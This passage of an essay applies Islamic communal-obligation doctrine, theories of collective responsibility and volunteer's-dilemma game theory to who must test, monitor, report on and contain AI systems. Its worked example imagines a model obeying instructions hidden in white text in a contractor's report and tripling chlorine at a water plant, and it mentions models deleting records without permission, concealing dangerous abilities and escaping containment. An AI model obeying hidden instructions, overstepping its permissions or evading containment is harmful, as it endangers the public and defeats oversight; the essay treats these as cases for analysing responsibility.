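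AbuTaleb and colleagues, writing for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation, go into much more detail than the Academy. They think Islamic scholars took too long to judge social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. They want Muslims to examine a technology's purpose and design before it spreads, instead of limiting the damage afterwards. They weigh benefits against harms, giving priority to preventing harm, unless an act is clearly forbidden. In their main example, they conclude that AI should not issue religious rulings by itself, although qualified scholars may use it for research.

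AbuTaleb and colleagues also propose work that a few people could do for everyone. Scholars, technologists and lawyers would form a consortium to set standards and audit AI systems, and seminaries would publish a list of AI questions in order of priority. Either proposal could be a communal obligation, but they do not say that either is. They end by calling the work "a collective responsibility", but it would be a stretch to read this as a legal classification, because they use the term *fard kifaya* elsewhere in the paper and could have used it here.

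Neither the Academy nor AbuTaleb and colleagues have classed an AI task as a communal obligation, so the classifications that follow are inferences from the older doctrine.

### Which tasks can people finish?

Wahb credits al-Qarāfī, al-Subkī and the fourteenth-century jurist al-Zarkashī with dividing communal obligations into those that people must perform once and those they must perform whenever the need arises. For example, the duty to rescue a drowning man is fulfilled once someone saves him, while the duties to hold funerals and teach religion recur.

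In his *Furuq*, a book on legal distinctions, al-Qarāfī explained why some duties are communal. Once somebody has pulled a drowning man out of the water, anyone else who dives in achieves nothing, so requiring everyone to do it would be pointless. The noon prayer is different because each worshipper's humility before God is a fresh benefit, so God required the prayer of each person.

Al-Zarkashī applied the distinction within communal obligations, some of which are still useful to perform after one person has done so. Another student of religion may understand something the first one missed, and a second funeral prayer is another plea for the dead man.

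Renewal can mean either that the need returns, as when another neighbour dies, or that more people can add something by performing the duty while the need stays the same.

Al-Mutawallī and al-Nawawī, Shafiʿi jurists of the eleventh and thirteenth centuries, disagreed about people who perform a communal duty after others have done enough to fulfil it. Suppose a traveller arrives late for a funeral and prays over the dead man by himself. Al-Nawawī held that the traveller also performs the obligation, even though he could have stayed away without doing wrong because others had already prayed. On the opposing view, the obligation has already ended, so his prayer is voluntary.

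The dispute is about the status of the latecomer's act, since both views agree that he could have stayed at home without sin. It makes sense only where a later act can still achieve something, unlike diving into a river when no one is left to save.

Some testing of AI models can be done once for everyone. Varun Magesh and colleagues (2024), cited by AbuTaleb and colleagues, tested AI tools for legal research and found that two of them invented material 17 percent of the time and a third did so 34 percent of the time. Once these figures were public, a law firm could learn that it should check the tools' answers without repeating the whole evaluation.

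The results soon became outdated, though. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that newer models rarely invent citations but still misunderstand the context of cases. They add that developers can update a system overnight and may introduce errors without users knowing. A test may settle a question about one version of a model, but somebody has to test the next version too, just as each new death in the village requires another funeral.

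A second laboratory that repeats a test on the same version may find something new, or at least confirm the first laboratory's result. On al-Nawawī's reasoning, it would also be performing the duty. But if ten laboratories have already confirmed an obvious flaw, an eleventh would add almost nothing by confirming it again, and would do better to look for something else.

Much safety research also follows the pattern of religious study. If somebody publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is concealing a dangerous ability, nobody has to invent it again. But researchers can improve on the method, and new models may require different methods, so the field will always have work left after a particular problem is solved.

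Incident reporting is closer to giving evidence in court, which Wahb lists among the communal obligations. If six engineers see a model delete a client's records without permission, one full report to somebody who can act may be enough, though a second could help if it adds details the first one missed. If only one engineer sees it, the duty falls on her individually. Each new incident needs its own report.

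A model must be monitored for as long as it is in use, because yesterday's observations don't show what it is doing today. Several people can take turns, but someone must always be on duty.

A public warning can fulfil the duty if it concerns one particular danger. In Qur'an 9:122, the people who stay to study must warn the others when they return, and a single clear warning may be enough for a whole village. The duty would remain until the people at risk had heard the warning in a form they could understand, so an article in an English technical journal would not be enough for users who cannot read English.

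### Best shots and weakest links

The jurists' division is about whether further work is useful. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer asked a related question in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) about how people's separate contributions combine to produce a good they all share.

Contributions to a public good usually add up. If ten households each give $100 towards a streetlight, the street has $1,000 to spend. But for a best-shot good, only the best contribution counts. Hirshleifer imagined several missile batteries defending a city against one incoming nuclear missile. The city is safe if any one battery hits the missile. A weakest-link good depends only on the worst contribution. His example was a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast, and the sea can come in over the lowest wall.

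Here is roughly how the AI tasks fit the two schemes:

| Task | When is it finished? | How do contributions combine? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing for a particular flaw | When someone finds it, or has searched well enough, in that version | Best-shot |
| Safety research | When someone solves the particular problem, though the field continues | Mostly best-shot |
| Incident reporting | When someone who can act has a full report of that incident | Sum, because many reports together can reveal a pattern |
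| Monitoring | Never, while the model is in use | Sum, because each observer can cover more of its use |
| Public warning | When the people at risk have heard and understood | Best-shot if one warning can reach everyone, otherwise sum |
| Containing dangerous systems | Never, while the systems exist | Weakest-link |

The difference between best-shot and weakest-link tasks is large even with modest numbers. Suppose ten teams are looking for the flaw that lets a model give out the nerve agent recipe, and each has a 10% chance of finding it, independent of the others. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one team finds it is about 65%.

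An eleventh team would raise this to about 69%. A 95% chance of finding the flaw would require 29 such teams. This calculation helps define "enough people", although somebody still has to decide how high the chance should be.

Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous AI system, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it contained. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Each developer seems fairly safe on its own, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one system gets out.

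An eleventh developer with the same record would lower the chance that everyone succeeds to about 57%. For ten developers to have a 95% chance of containing all their systems, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable. If one makes no effort and its system escapes, the other nine cannot make up for it by being more careful.

Independence is a strong assumption in both examples. Teams that use the same published tests tend to miss the same flaws. At the extreme, if all ten teams always succeed or fail together, their chance of finding the flaw is 10% rather than 65%, the same as for a single team. A community that wants enough testing should therefore consider how varied the teams' methods are as well as how many teams there are.

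Developers' chances of containing their systems may also be linked, for example because they all rely on the same security software. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance that all ten contain their systems rises from 60% to 95%, but in the remaining 5% of cases all ten systems escape at once.

### Why each developer owes restraint

The rule that "if some people perform it, it falls away from the rest" makes good sense for the nerve agent flaw. Once one team has found the flaw and told the people who need to know, the other nine teams can stop looking.

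Developers cannot fulfil the duty of containment on each other's behalf. If nine developers keep their systems under control, the tenth is still obliged to control its own, just as a man is still obliged not to steal when all his neighbours are honest.

Al-Qarāfī's argument about prayer leads to the same conclusion. Each developer's restraint prevents a harm that nobody else's restraint can prevent, so each adds a new benefit, and it makes sense to require restraint of everyone. He was not writing about companies, but his reason for making a duty individual applies to their restraint better than his reason for making a duty communal.

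Some people can sometimes fulfil a duty for others even when everyone's protection depends on the weakest link. Wahb lists protecting borders among the communal obligations, and an enemy can come through the weakest post on a border just as the sea comes over the lowest wall on Hirshleifer's island. But soldiers can replace each other. If one falls ill, another can take his post, and the community has done its duty when every post has a guard. Similarly, a healthy landowner on the island could build his sick neighbour's wall.

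A developer's safety duty can be communal only if someone else can carry it out. Others can take on part of containment, because a developer with poor security could move its system to a better-guarded laboratory. But the laboratory could not stop the developer from secretly keeping a copy, so the developer itself must refrain from keeping one.

Some jobs also change type partway through. Finding a flaw in a model that anybody can download is a best-shot task, but fixing the flaw may require every deployer to install a new version. The team that finds the flaw frees others from searching for it, but also gives each deployer a task it could previously have claimed not to know about.

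### Can enforcing restraint be a communal duty?

A defender of the communal model could accept all this and reply that the community also has a duty to make sure each developer shows the restraint it owes, and that some people can perform this duty for everyone.

The older doctrine supports this well. Wahb explains that the communal duty to forbid wrong includes preventing others from doing it, as well as speaking against it. Al-Juwaynī, an eleventh-century jurist, ranked appointing judges and protecting the oppressed among the most important communal obligations. A town may need only one court, and residents who never serve as judges have done nothing wrong, though each must still refrain from stealing.

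An AI inspectorate could similarly allow a fairly small group to make everyone considerably safer. Suppose inspectors visit the ten developers and catch half of all containment failures before a system escapes. Each developer's chance of success rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance that all ten succeed rises from about 60% to about 78%.

The benefit depends on which developers the inspectors can visit. Suppose the tenth developer is careless, with only a 50% chance of containing its system, and its country refuses to admit inspectors. Without any inspections, the chance that all ten developers contain their systems is about 32%. If inspectors visit the other nine, it rises to only about 40%. Hiring more inspectors for those nine would help a little, but the community would gain much more from inspecting the tenth.

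Enforcement can be a communal obligation, but a community does not fulfil it just by having an inspectorate. The inspectorate has to reach every developer with a dangerous system. Until it does, the people who could extend its reach are still obligated to do so.

Enforcement does not replace the developer's own duty. A thief in a town without a court is still a thief, and the townspeople commit a separate wrong by failing to appoint a judge. Likewise, a developer that passes inspection but knows about a weak lock the inspectors missed still has to fix it.

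## Does communal obligation solve the problem of many hands?

When an AI system escapes, it is easy to blame a developer that knew its containment was weak. Blame is much harder to place when a harm involves several organisations that each knew a little, or each thought preventing it was somebody else's job. These are all called problems of many hands, but a communal obligation helps with some of them much more than others.

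### What the problem is

Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He pointed out that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole group. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and did so willingly.

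Thompson's problem could be that someone in the group is guilty but hard to identify. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, 2015) defines the problem more narrowly. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book applies the term to situations where it is reasonable to hold the group responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any of its members responsible. An earlier article on climate change, *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011), calls this a gap in the distribution of responsibility.

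Such gaps may be rarer than they look. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that philosophers have been too quick to claim that they exist. In later work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. If a bridge collapses at rush hour, for example, one engineer may be responsible for the collapse and another for failing to close the road, even if neither is responsible for the whole disaster.

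The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, noting that groups and companies make most software. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who reconsider her argument for machine learning, describe three other barriers to accountability that she identified: developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Blaming the computer would not work in Islamic law if AbuTaleb and colleagues are right that an AI system cannot be a mukallaf, but the other excuses are still available.

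Sometimes nobody can be blamed for a harm because nobody knew enough to prevent it, no single person's action would have changed the outcome, or nobody had the job of preventing it.

### Four organisations and one untested hazard

Suppose a water company uses an AI model to read its contractors' maintenance reports and adjust the chlorine at a treatment plant. The model sometimes follows instructions hidden in files it should only read. Somebody hides one in a report, in white text on a white page. The model triples the chlorine, and 300 people fall ill. A test with a few doctored files would have exposed the weakness, but nobody ran one.

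| Organisation | What it tested or checked | Who it thought had tested files | Its evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Instructions hidden in web pages | The auditor | The auditor's proposal listed "hidden instructions" |
| Auditor | Whether users could get dangerous advice from the model | The developer | One of the developer's engineers told her his team had done it |
| Regulator | The developer's and the auditor's reports | One of the two | Both reports mentioned hidden instructions |
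| Water company | Whether the model calculated doses correctly | Somebody, before the regulator registered the model | The model was on the regulator's register |

Suppose first that all four beliefs were reasonable. By the ordinary criteria for fault, which Thompson (2014) gives in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it, and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Each organisation's omission helped to cause the illness, since any one of the four could have prevented it by running the test. But each was reasonably ignorant that the test was missing, so none is at fault.

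The communal rule leads to the same result. Al-Qarāfī held that if two groups each reasonably assume the other has performed a duty, neither is still bound by it, and his reasoning also applies to four groups. So if everyone's mistake was reasonable, a communal obligation still leaves no one responsible for the failure.

The rule is more useful when we consider how good each party's evidence was. Jurists required a strong supposition that somebody had performed the duty or was performing it. The auditor had this, because someone who should have known told her the work was done. The developer had only a proposal showing what the auditor meant to do. It received her final report before releasing the model and could have seen that the report didn't cover files. The regulator's staff could have noticed that neither report gave results for files. The water company had no evidence of a test and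 guessed that a registered model must be safe.

An investigator using ordinary criteria might also call some of these beliefs careless. But the water company could reply that testing the model for hidden instructions was never its responsibility, so it had no reason to check whether others had done it. On the majority view of communal obligation, that reply fails. The duty binds everyone able to perform it or help with it until they have good reason to think it done, and a company in doubt has to ask. (Applying these rules to the four organisations is an inference, as is every later verdict on them.)

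### When nobody knew enough

*Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* starts from the plausible principle that a person is not to blame for a bad outcome if she did not know, and could not have known, that her action would cause it. The second condition is harder to apply, because what she could have known often depends on what others would have told her.

Suppose the weakness had appeared too rarely for a test with a few doctored files to reveal it. The developer knew that the model very occasionally obeyed instructions hidden in web pages. The water company knew that anybody could email it a file that looked like a contractor's report. Neither fact was alarming by itself, but anyone who knew both could have seen the danger.

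Both organisations can truthfully say that they did not know about the danger. Ignorance is less of an excuse under the communal rule, at least for those theorists who expected people to inquire. It is reasonable to expect that of someone who already has half of a warning. Al-Shatibi's duty to enable others would also require the developer to tell the companies relying on its model what it knew.

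In his later article, Thompson moves the ordinary criteria partway in the same direction. He argues that an executive can be at fault without foreseeing a particular subordinate's specific mistake, because certain patterns of failure are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. Failure to pass on warnings is surely one of them.

Some hazards are hard to foresee. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their behaviour depends partly on what they learn, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control it. On his account, it would be unfair to blame people for what they could not control, and the machine cannot bear blame, so nobody is responsible.

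Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology does not open any such gap, because the practices by which people hold one another responsible can adapt. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in the same year that there are several gaps. One concerns who is to blame after a harm, and another whether the people who make and use a system recognise a duty to prevent harm. A communal obligation bears much more directly on the duty to prevent harm than on blame.

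According to Van de Poel and Sand, new technologies, including AI, can carry risks that are unknown rather than just uncertain, and that people may be unable to discover until they occur. Many philosophers assume that nobody can be responsible for what is beyond their control. If that is right, it is unclear who could be responsible for such a risk.

The communal rule cannot make anyone responsible for a hazard that nobody could have discovered, since nobody owes what is beyond their capacity. It can make people answer for what they did control. A developer may be unable to predict what a model will do in a waterworks but can predict that it will sometimes do something unexpected. The developer can watch for unexpected behavior, and the water company can keep the model away from the chlorine controls until somebody has done so. Just as people beside a fast river may have to learn to swim,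 a society that relies on models it does not understand may have a duty to support research into them. If everyone has done all this and an undiscoverable hazard still causes harm, nobody should be blamed, though the victims may still need compensation.

### When one person's act would have changed nothing

People sometimes excuse their inaction by saying that acting would have made no difference. None of the four organisations can use this excuse in the original case, because a single test would have exposed the weakness. The auditor could hardly argue that her test was unnecessary on the grounds that three others could have run it, since none of them did. If nobody provides a best-shot good, each person who could have provided it made a difference by not acting.

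The excuse is stronger when a task needs more than one person. In an example from *Being implicated*, an earthquake brings down a house and a beam pins a man to the floor. Three passersby, unaware of each other, hear his cries but keep walking because the site is dirty and the weather is bad, and the man dies. Two people could have moved the beam, but one person could neither have moved it nor fetched help, so no single passerby's indifference explains the death. It still seems right to be indignant with all three for the death itself, as well as for ignoring the cries.

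The same could happen with the water company. Suppose the weakness appears only when the model is connected to the plant's controls, and only the developer's tools can detect it, so neither organisation could find it alone. If neither offers to help, each can point out that its own efforts would have failed anyway because the other refused.

Jurists dealt with this by holding that a task binds every available person when it needs all of them. Al-Ṭūfī applied this to soldiers when the army would otherwise be too small. Al-Shatibi's approach makes each person's part even more definite. The developer has to offer its tools, and the water company has to provide access to the plant. If the developer offers and the water company refuses, the developer has done its part even though the weakness stays hidden.

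Many small omissions are harder to deal with. Al-Shatibi argued that an act can be recommended for each person but obligatory for the community as a whole, which must not let the practice die out. For example, a villager may be free to stay home from prayers at the mosque, but if all the villagers do, the village will soon have no congregation.

Suppose 10,000 people use an AI model at work, and the developer's staff will investigate a fault only after 50 reports. One more report will almost never determine whether they investigate, so any user may feel free not to report the fault. But if no one reports it, the staff will never learn of it. On al-Shatibi's reasoning, the users together would have a duty to keep the practice of reporting going.

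This argument has two difficulties. The first is that if each user is free to say nothing, and all 10,000 say nothing, the group has failed although no member has done anything wrong. This is the gap that van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define, so the argument would produce the problem it was meant to solve. To avoid this, the argument has to make each user's freedom conditional, so that she may skip the report only while she has good reason to think enough others are reporting.

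The other difficulty is that total omission is unusual. If 30 users report the fault, reporting has not disappeared, but the developer still does nothing because it needs 50. One could extend al-Shatibi's argument to cover this, since a practice too weak to produce its benefit is little better than none. But the users would also need to know how many reports had been made. If the developer published the number, a user who saw that it was 30 would know she still had a duty to report.

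*Taxing Meat* takes a simpler approach to people whose meat-eating contributes to antibiotic resistance. It argues that each person's effect may be imperceptible, but someone who keeps contributing still violates a requirement to do her fair share towards preventing the problem. By this standard, each user of the model should report the faults she sees, whatever anyone else does.

Fair shares work well for a report that takes two minutes, because asking everyone to file one is a small burden and nobody has to guess how many others have reported. They work much less well for a month of expert testing. If 500 companies use the same model, having all of them repeat the same test would be wasteful, and a rule that releases the others from the duty once enough companies have done the test makes more sense.

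### When nobody had the job

People usually think an omission is blameworthy only if the person had a duty to act. Contracts and job descriptions set many of these duties, but a task can be missing from all of them because nobody thought of it. The auditor's contract with the developer did not mention files. The regulator's procedure was to read reports, and its staff had read them. If each organisation did everything on its list, it is hard to say whose duty it was to run the missing test.

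A communal obligation is most useful here because it exists before anyone assigns the work. Under it, somebody had to test files whether or not the contract covered them. The four organisations had to do the work or make sure somebody did, which in practice would mean agreeing on who would test what.

Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart have a similar idea in "occasional collections", groups of people who share no aim but whom one can reasonably expect to organise themselves to prevent a harm or do some good. Their main case is a manure processing facility in the Netherlands that involved farmers, agricultural organisations, the Ministry of Agriculture and the European Community. They suggest that people who help design a procedure for dividing responsibilities will be able to agree that the result is fair.

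The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts this, because people with different moral theories may not agree on a fair division, or even on what "fair" means. Jurists had a partial answer, because they used ability and nearness to determine who is bound even while people are still arguing. The four organisations could spend months disputing how to divide the testing fairly, but all of them would still be obliged to make sure somebody ran the test before the model had anything to do with the chlorine.

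Still, when a duty falls on everyone who is able, individuals may not know what they each have to do. In a later article, Thompson recommends naming particular people as overseers, who monitor how an organisation works and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this, people will know whom to blame, even if the next failure results from many people's actions. He concedes the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more of them, though with clearly defined jobs. The two ideas fit together well, because the communal obligation gives the four organisations a reason to appoint an overseer, who is then a specific person to contact about the obligation.

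### Other accounts of what unorganised people owe

Philosophers have long argued about whether people who are not organised as a group can share a duty. In 1970 Virginia Held imagined strangers in a subway car watching a bully beat a defenceless passenger. She argued that we can reasonably hold such a random collection of people responsible for failing to act together when it is obvious what they should do. If it is not obvious, they may be responsible for failing to form a group that could decide what to do.

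*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* objects that this adds nothing to the responsibility of individuals. A passenger who tried to get the others to help is not part of the group that failed. That leaves only people who are each to blame for doing nothing, and no separate entity to blame.

The objection barely affects the juristic rule, because on the majority view the rule binds each person and does not depend on such an entity. A passenger who stands up and calls for help has done her part, and each of the others is responsible for failing to act.

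Stephanie Collins argued in the 2010s that only a group with a way of making decisions can have duties of its own. When a serious problem requires such a group, unorganised people each have a duty to work towards forming one. On her account, each of the four organisations in the water case should have tried to set up a body to divide the testing. Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks that people can hold a duty jointly without first forming such a group, if they can act together. She might say that the developer and the water company already had a joint duty to find a weakness that neither could find alone.

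Both accounts handle jobs that need several people better than the two-clause formula does. But when one person can finish the job, forming a group may be a distraction. The auditor could have spent an afternoon testing files instead of trying to set up a committee.

Iris Marion Young approached responsibility through injustice rather than rescue. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) explains that Young's "social connection model" makes people jointly responsible for an injustice if they take part in the processes that produce it or benefit from the institutions behind it. For sweatshops, those responsible include states, manufacturers, shoppers and even the exploited workers, who know the conditions well and have strong reasons to change them. What each should do depends partly on how much power they have.

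Buddeberg applies the model to AI, drawing on a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant about the people who prepare data for AI systems, many of them on very short contracts and at or below subsistence pay. Users benefit from this work, but most know nothing about it. Under Young's model, they share responsibility because they are connected to the work. A communal obligation would bind them only if they could help to change the workers' conditions and knew about them or could find out. Young's model is stronger here because a user who has benefited from someone's bad treatment seems to owe more than a stranger who is equally able to help.

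Buddeberg also draws on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone able to take part in public discussion shares responsibility for discovering problems and making sure that someone is assigned to solve them. This shared responsibility comes before the duties of particular people and does not replace them. No fixed authority judges whether people have met it, since anyone affected can ask for reasons. In the water case, the people who fell ill could ask all four organisations why they thought the model was safe, including those with no legal liability. Buddeberg argues that the discussion must also cover the rules themselves, because a rule such as the regulator's procedure may allow or even cause an injustice.

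Apel's responsibility, like communal obligation on the majority view, binds everyone before anyone has divided up the work. But Buddeberg expects this responsibility to continue for as long as the technology and its uses keep changing. That suits a public debate about AI, but a company needs a more definite answer about whether somebody still has to test the model for hidden instructions.

The jurists' rule specifies more fully than any of the philosophical accounts when people may stop, when they may rely on others and when the duty returns. But it does not measure how much more a powerful company owes than a weak one, and it barely addresses who created the danger or profited from it. Under the rule, the developer that built the faulty model and a university that merely has the skill to test it could have the same duty to examine it. Most people would think the developer owed much more,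 but the two-clause formula does not explain why.

### Does blaming everyone blame nobody in particular?

If everyone is sinful when nobody acts, the developer's chief engineer and a clerk at the water company may seem equally guilty. Thompson makes a similar objection to holding only organisations responsible. He argues that their members are then either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

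Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals and listed general failures, most prominently a "failure of imagination". Thompson remarks that presumably everyone should be more imaginative, but that does not help anyone decide which office to reform. The commission's report also described information that had not been shared, but it did not name the people who should have shared it.

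Studies in other fields point to the same danger. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish funders, warns that when a whole group is responsible for putting research results into practice, the work may become nobody's responsibility. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that as more people become involved in a problem, each person's part becomes smaller and harder to single out, so people feel less accountable.

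The best reply is that fault under the communal rule depends on what each person knew and could do. Al-Shāfiʿī blamed "those able to do it", and al-Isnawī tied the duty to each person's reasonable belief. The clerk, who had never heard of hidden instructions and had no say in how the company used the model, is not at fault. The official at the regulator, who read both reports and could have ordered a test, is heavily at fault. The auditor is much less at fault because she believed an engineer who should have known, though a second question might have revealed that he was thinking of web pages.

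The communal rule also differs from punishing a whole family or clan for one member's crime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes Joel Feinberg's account of that practice. Under the communal rule, people answer only for their own omissions, even if a great many people failed to act.

Communal obligation adds to ordinary individual responsibility even if fault depends on each person's knowledge and ability. A sceptic might object that individual responsibility would then be enough, but the duty to test files was in nobody's contract or procedure. Without a communal obligation, the regulator's official could say that she had read the reports as her job required. The communal obligation gave her a duty that her job description left out, and she can be personally at fault for neglecting it.

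People also do not split blame the way they split a bill. A strong swimmer who watches a man drown has done something seriously wrong. If nine others like her stand beside her and also watch, she has still done it, and their presence does not cut her guilt to a tenth.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, the jurists' rule separates people who are at fault from people who are not, but it has no scale for degrees of blame. Knowledge and power are reasons to blame some people more than others, but an investigator would have to decide how much more. Second, even after investigators have blamed everyone as far as they fairly can, the harm may be much greater than all the faults put together. Thompson sees this problem in every attempt to divide up responsibility for a disaster. Three hundred people fell ill because one company trusted a proposal, another trusted a register and an official read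 two reports too quickly. These failings are fairly ordinary, and a communal obligation does not make them as grave as the illness they caused.

The rule is more useful before a harm than after one. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart distinguish forward-looking responsibility, such as an obligation to bring something about, from backward-looking responsibility, such as blame or liability. The duty to act is forward-looking, while the clause about sin is backward-looking and applies only if the duty goes unmet. If somebody at the water company had asked before using the model whether anyone had tested it with doctored files, and asked to see the results, all four organisations would have learned within a day that nobody had, without needing to agree on whose fault it was.

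After the harm, blame depends on what each organisation believed and why. By then everyone has a reason to remember being told that the test was done, and the engineer who said so has a reason to remember saying something else. Thompson's overseer would help here too. Suppose the four organisations appoint one person to keep a list of hazards, recording who tested for each one, with a copy of the results. The others can rely on her list as long as they have good reason to think she is keeping it. If the line for hidden instructions in files is still blank when the water company connects the model to the chlorine, nobody who has seen the list can claim to have thought somebody else did the test.

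## What stops everyone from waiting for someone else to act?

An overseer's list can show people that a test is missing, but each of them may still leave it to somebody else. The rule for communal obligations seems to encourage this, because a duty lapses once others have performed it, and so the easiest way to be rid of it is to wait. Individual obligations such as prayer don't create this temptation.

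### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this kind of waiting as a game. Each player decides whether to make a sacrifice, and one player's sacrifice is enough to benefit everybody. Each would prefer that someone else make it, but if they all wait, they all lose.

Suppose ten water companies use the same AI model. Testing it with doctored files would cost one company $20,000 and save each of the ten from a $100,000 loss. A company would run the test if it knew the other nine would do nothing, but would keep its money if it knew another company would run it. The best choice therefore depends on what the others do, which Diekmann notes distinguishes this game from other social traps. If only one company is able to run the test, its self-interest and duty agree, because a communal obligation becomes an individual one when nobody else can perform it.

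The difficulty comes when the companies choose at the same time without knowing what the others will do. Call the benefit b, the cost c and the number of players n. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player could improve on by changing only her own. If all the players behave alike, each one refrains with some probability q, which follows from comparing the two options:

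- A player who acts gets b − c for certain.
- A player who waits gets b unless all n − 1 of the others also refrain, so on average she gets b × (1 − q^(n−1)).

In equilibrium these are equal, so q^(n−1) = c/b. Each player refrains with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and nobody acts with probability (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

For the water companies, c/b is 0.2. With two companies, there is a 4% chance that nobody runs the test. With ten, the chance is about 17%, because each added company gives the others another reason to wait. The chance never passes 20%, because above that a company would do better to run the test itself.

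The companies gain nothing on average by waiting. In equilibrium, each can expect $80,000, the same amount it would get by running the test itself.

### Adding shared fault

Under the second clause of the juristic formula, everyone who could have acted is at fault if nobody does, which makes waiting riskier. One way to model this is to add a penalty, s, for every player when nobody acts. A player who waits then risks both losing b and suffering s, so b + s replaces b in the formulas. If the penalty is three times the benefit, or $300,000 for each company, the chance that none of the ten runs the test falls from 17% to about 4%.

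| Players | Each player acts (no penalty) | Nobody acts (no penalty) | Nobody acts (each suffers 3b) | Nobody acts (all share 3b equally) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 4.9% | 19% |

The last column shows why it matters that the jurists did not divide the fault. If 100 people each bear a hundredth of it, the penalty has almost no effect, but if each bears all of it, a large group is nearly as safe as a group of ten.

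The penalty also leaves the players no worse off on average. Each still expects b − c, because failure is rarer with the penalty than without it. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) similarly finds that making failure more damaging makes it more likely that somebody provides the shared good, without necessarily leaving individuals worse off.

This model only illustrates the rule, and no jurist proposed it. It assumes that all players have the same burdens and benefits, that any one of them would succeed, and that each is certain to suffer the penalty and minds it as much as losing a fixed sum of money. Sin is not obviously like that, since a devout person may refuse to equate it with any sum of money and another person may give it no thought.

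The model also leaves out the excuse that jurists allowed to anyone who strongly supposed that others had performed the duty. With the penalty in place, each company can be 95% sure that at least one of the other nine will run the test. If that confidence were an excuse, no company would fear the penalty, and the confidence would no longer be justified. This supports the strict reading of the rule, under which expecting someone to act later does not excuse anyone.

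### What people do when others are present

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room to discuss college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and in one of them the speaker seemed to have a severe seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the voice was cut off. That fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among those who thought four others were.

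The victim needs only one person to come. If two people each have a 62% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. For five people at 31% each, it is about 84%. By the end of the seizure, the larger number of possible helpers almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance, but Darley and Latané calculated that in the first minute the victim was considerably better off with one or two listeners than with five. These groups are hypothetical, since each student was actually alone with a tape, and only 13 students were tested with the largest supposed group.

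The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders feel less responsible when others are present, expect less blame, and can tell themselves that "somebody else must be doing something". Under the jurists' rule, none of these reasons excuses a bystander, because the duty and the fault are not divided among the group and no one may rely on a guess that others are acting. The experiment did not test whether a student who believed in the rule would have left the room sooner.

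Half a century of such research showed that individuals are less likely to help when others are present. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) points out that this left open how often victims get help from anyone. The study examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by 1.1.

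Philpot and colleagues counted calming gestures as intervention and everyone present except the two main opponents as a bystander, which would include the opponents' friends. Helping was also fairly safe, according to *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2021). And people in a street can see whether anybody has stepped in, which Darley and Latané's students could not. Companies deciding whether to test a model are usually in the students' position, because they can't see whether anyone else has acted.

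Experiments with the game suggest that large groups do better than the equilibrium predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play it once for real money. One volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. In groups of three, 31% volunteered at the lower cost, almost exactly as predicted. In a group of 103, 21% volunteered, though the prediction was less than 1%. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none at the lower cost and more than half had none at the higher cost.

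*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. The paper explains this by assuming that people's choices are partly random. If everyone in a large group has even a small chance of volunteering against her own interest, somebody probably will.

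This is encouraging for duties that almost anyone can perform, but less so for AI. The subjects were risking a few euros and were not competing for customers. A board of directors is also less likely than a hundred students to spend money on impulse. For tests that only a handful of companies can run, the results from groups of three may be the better guide.

### Asking, rewarding and assigning

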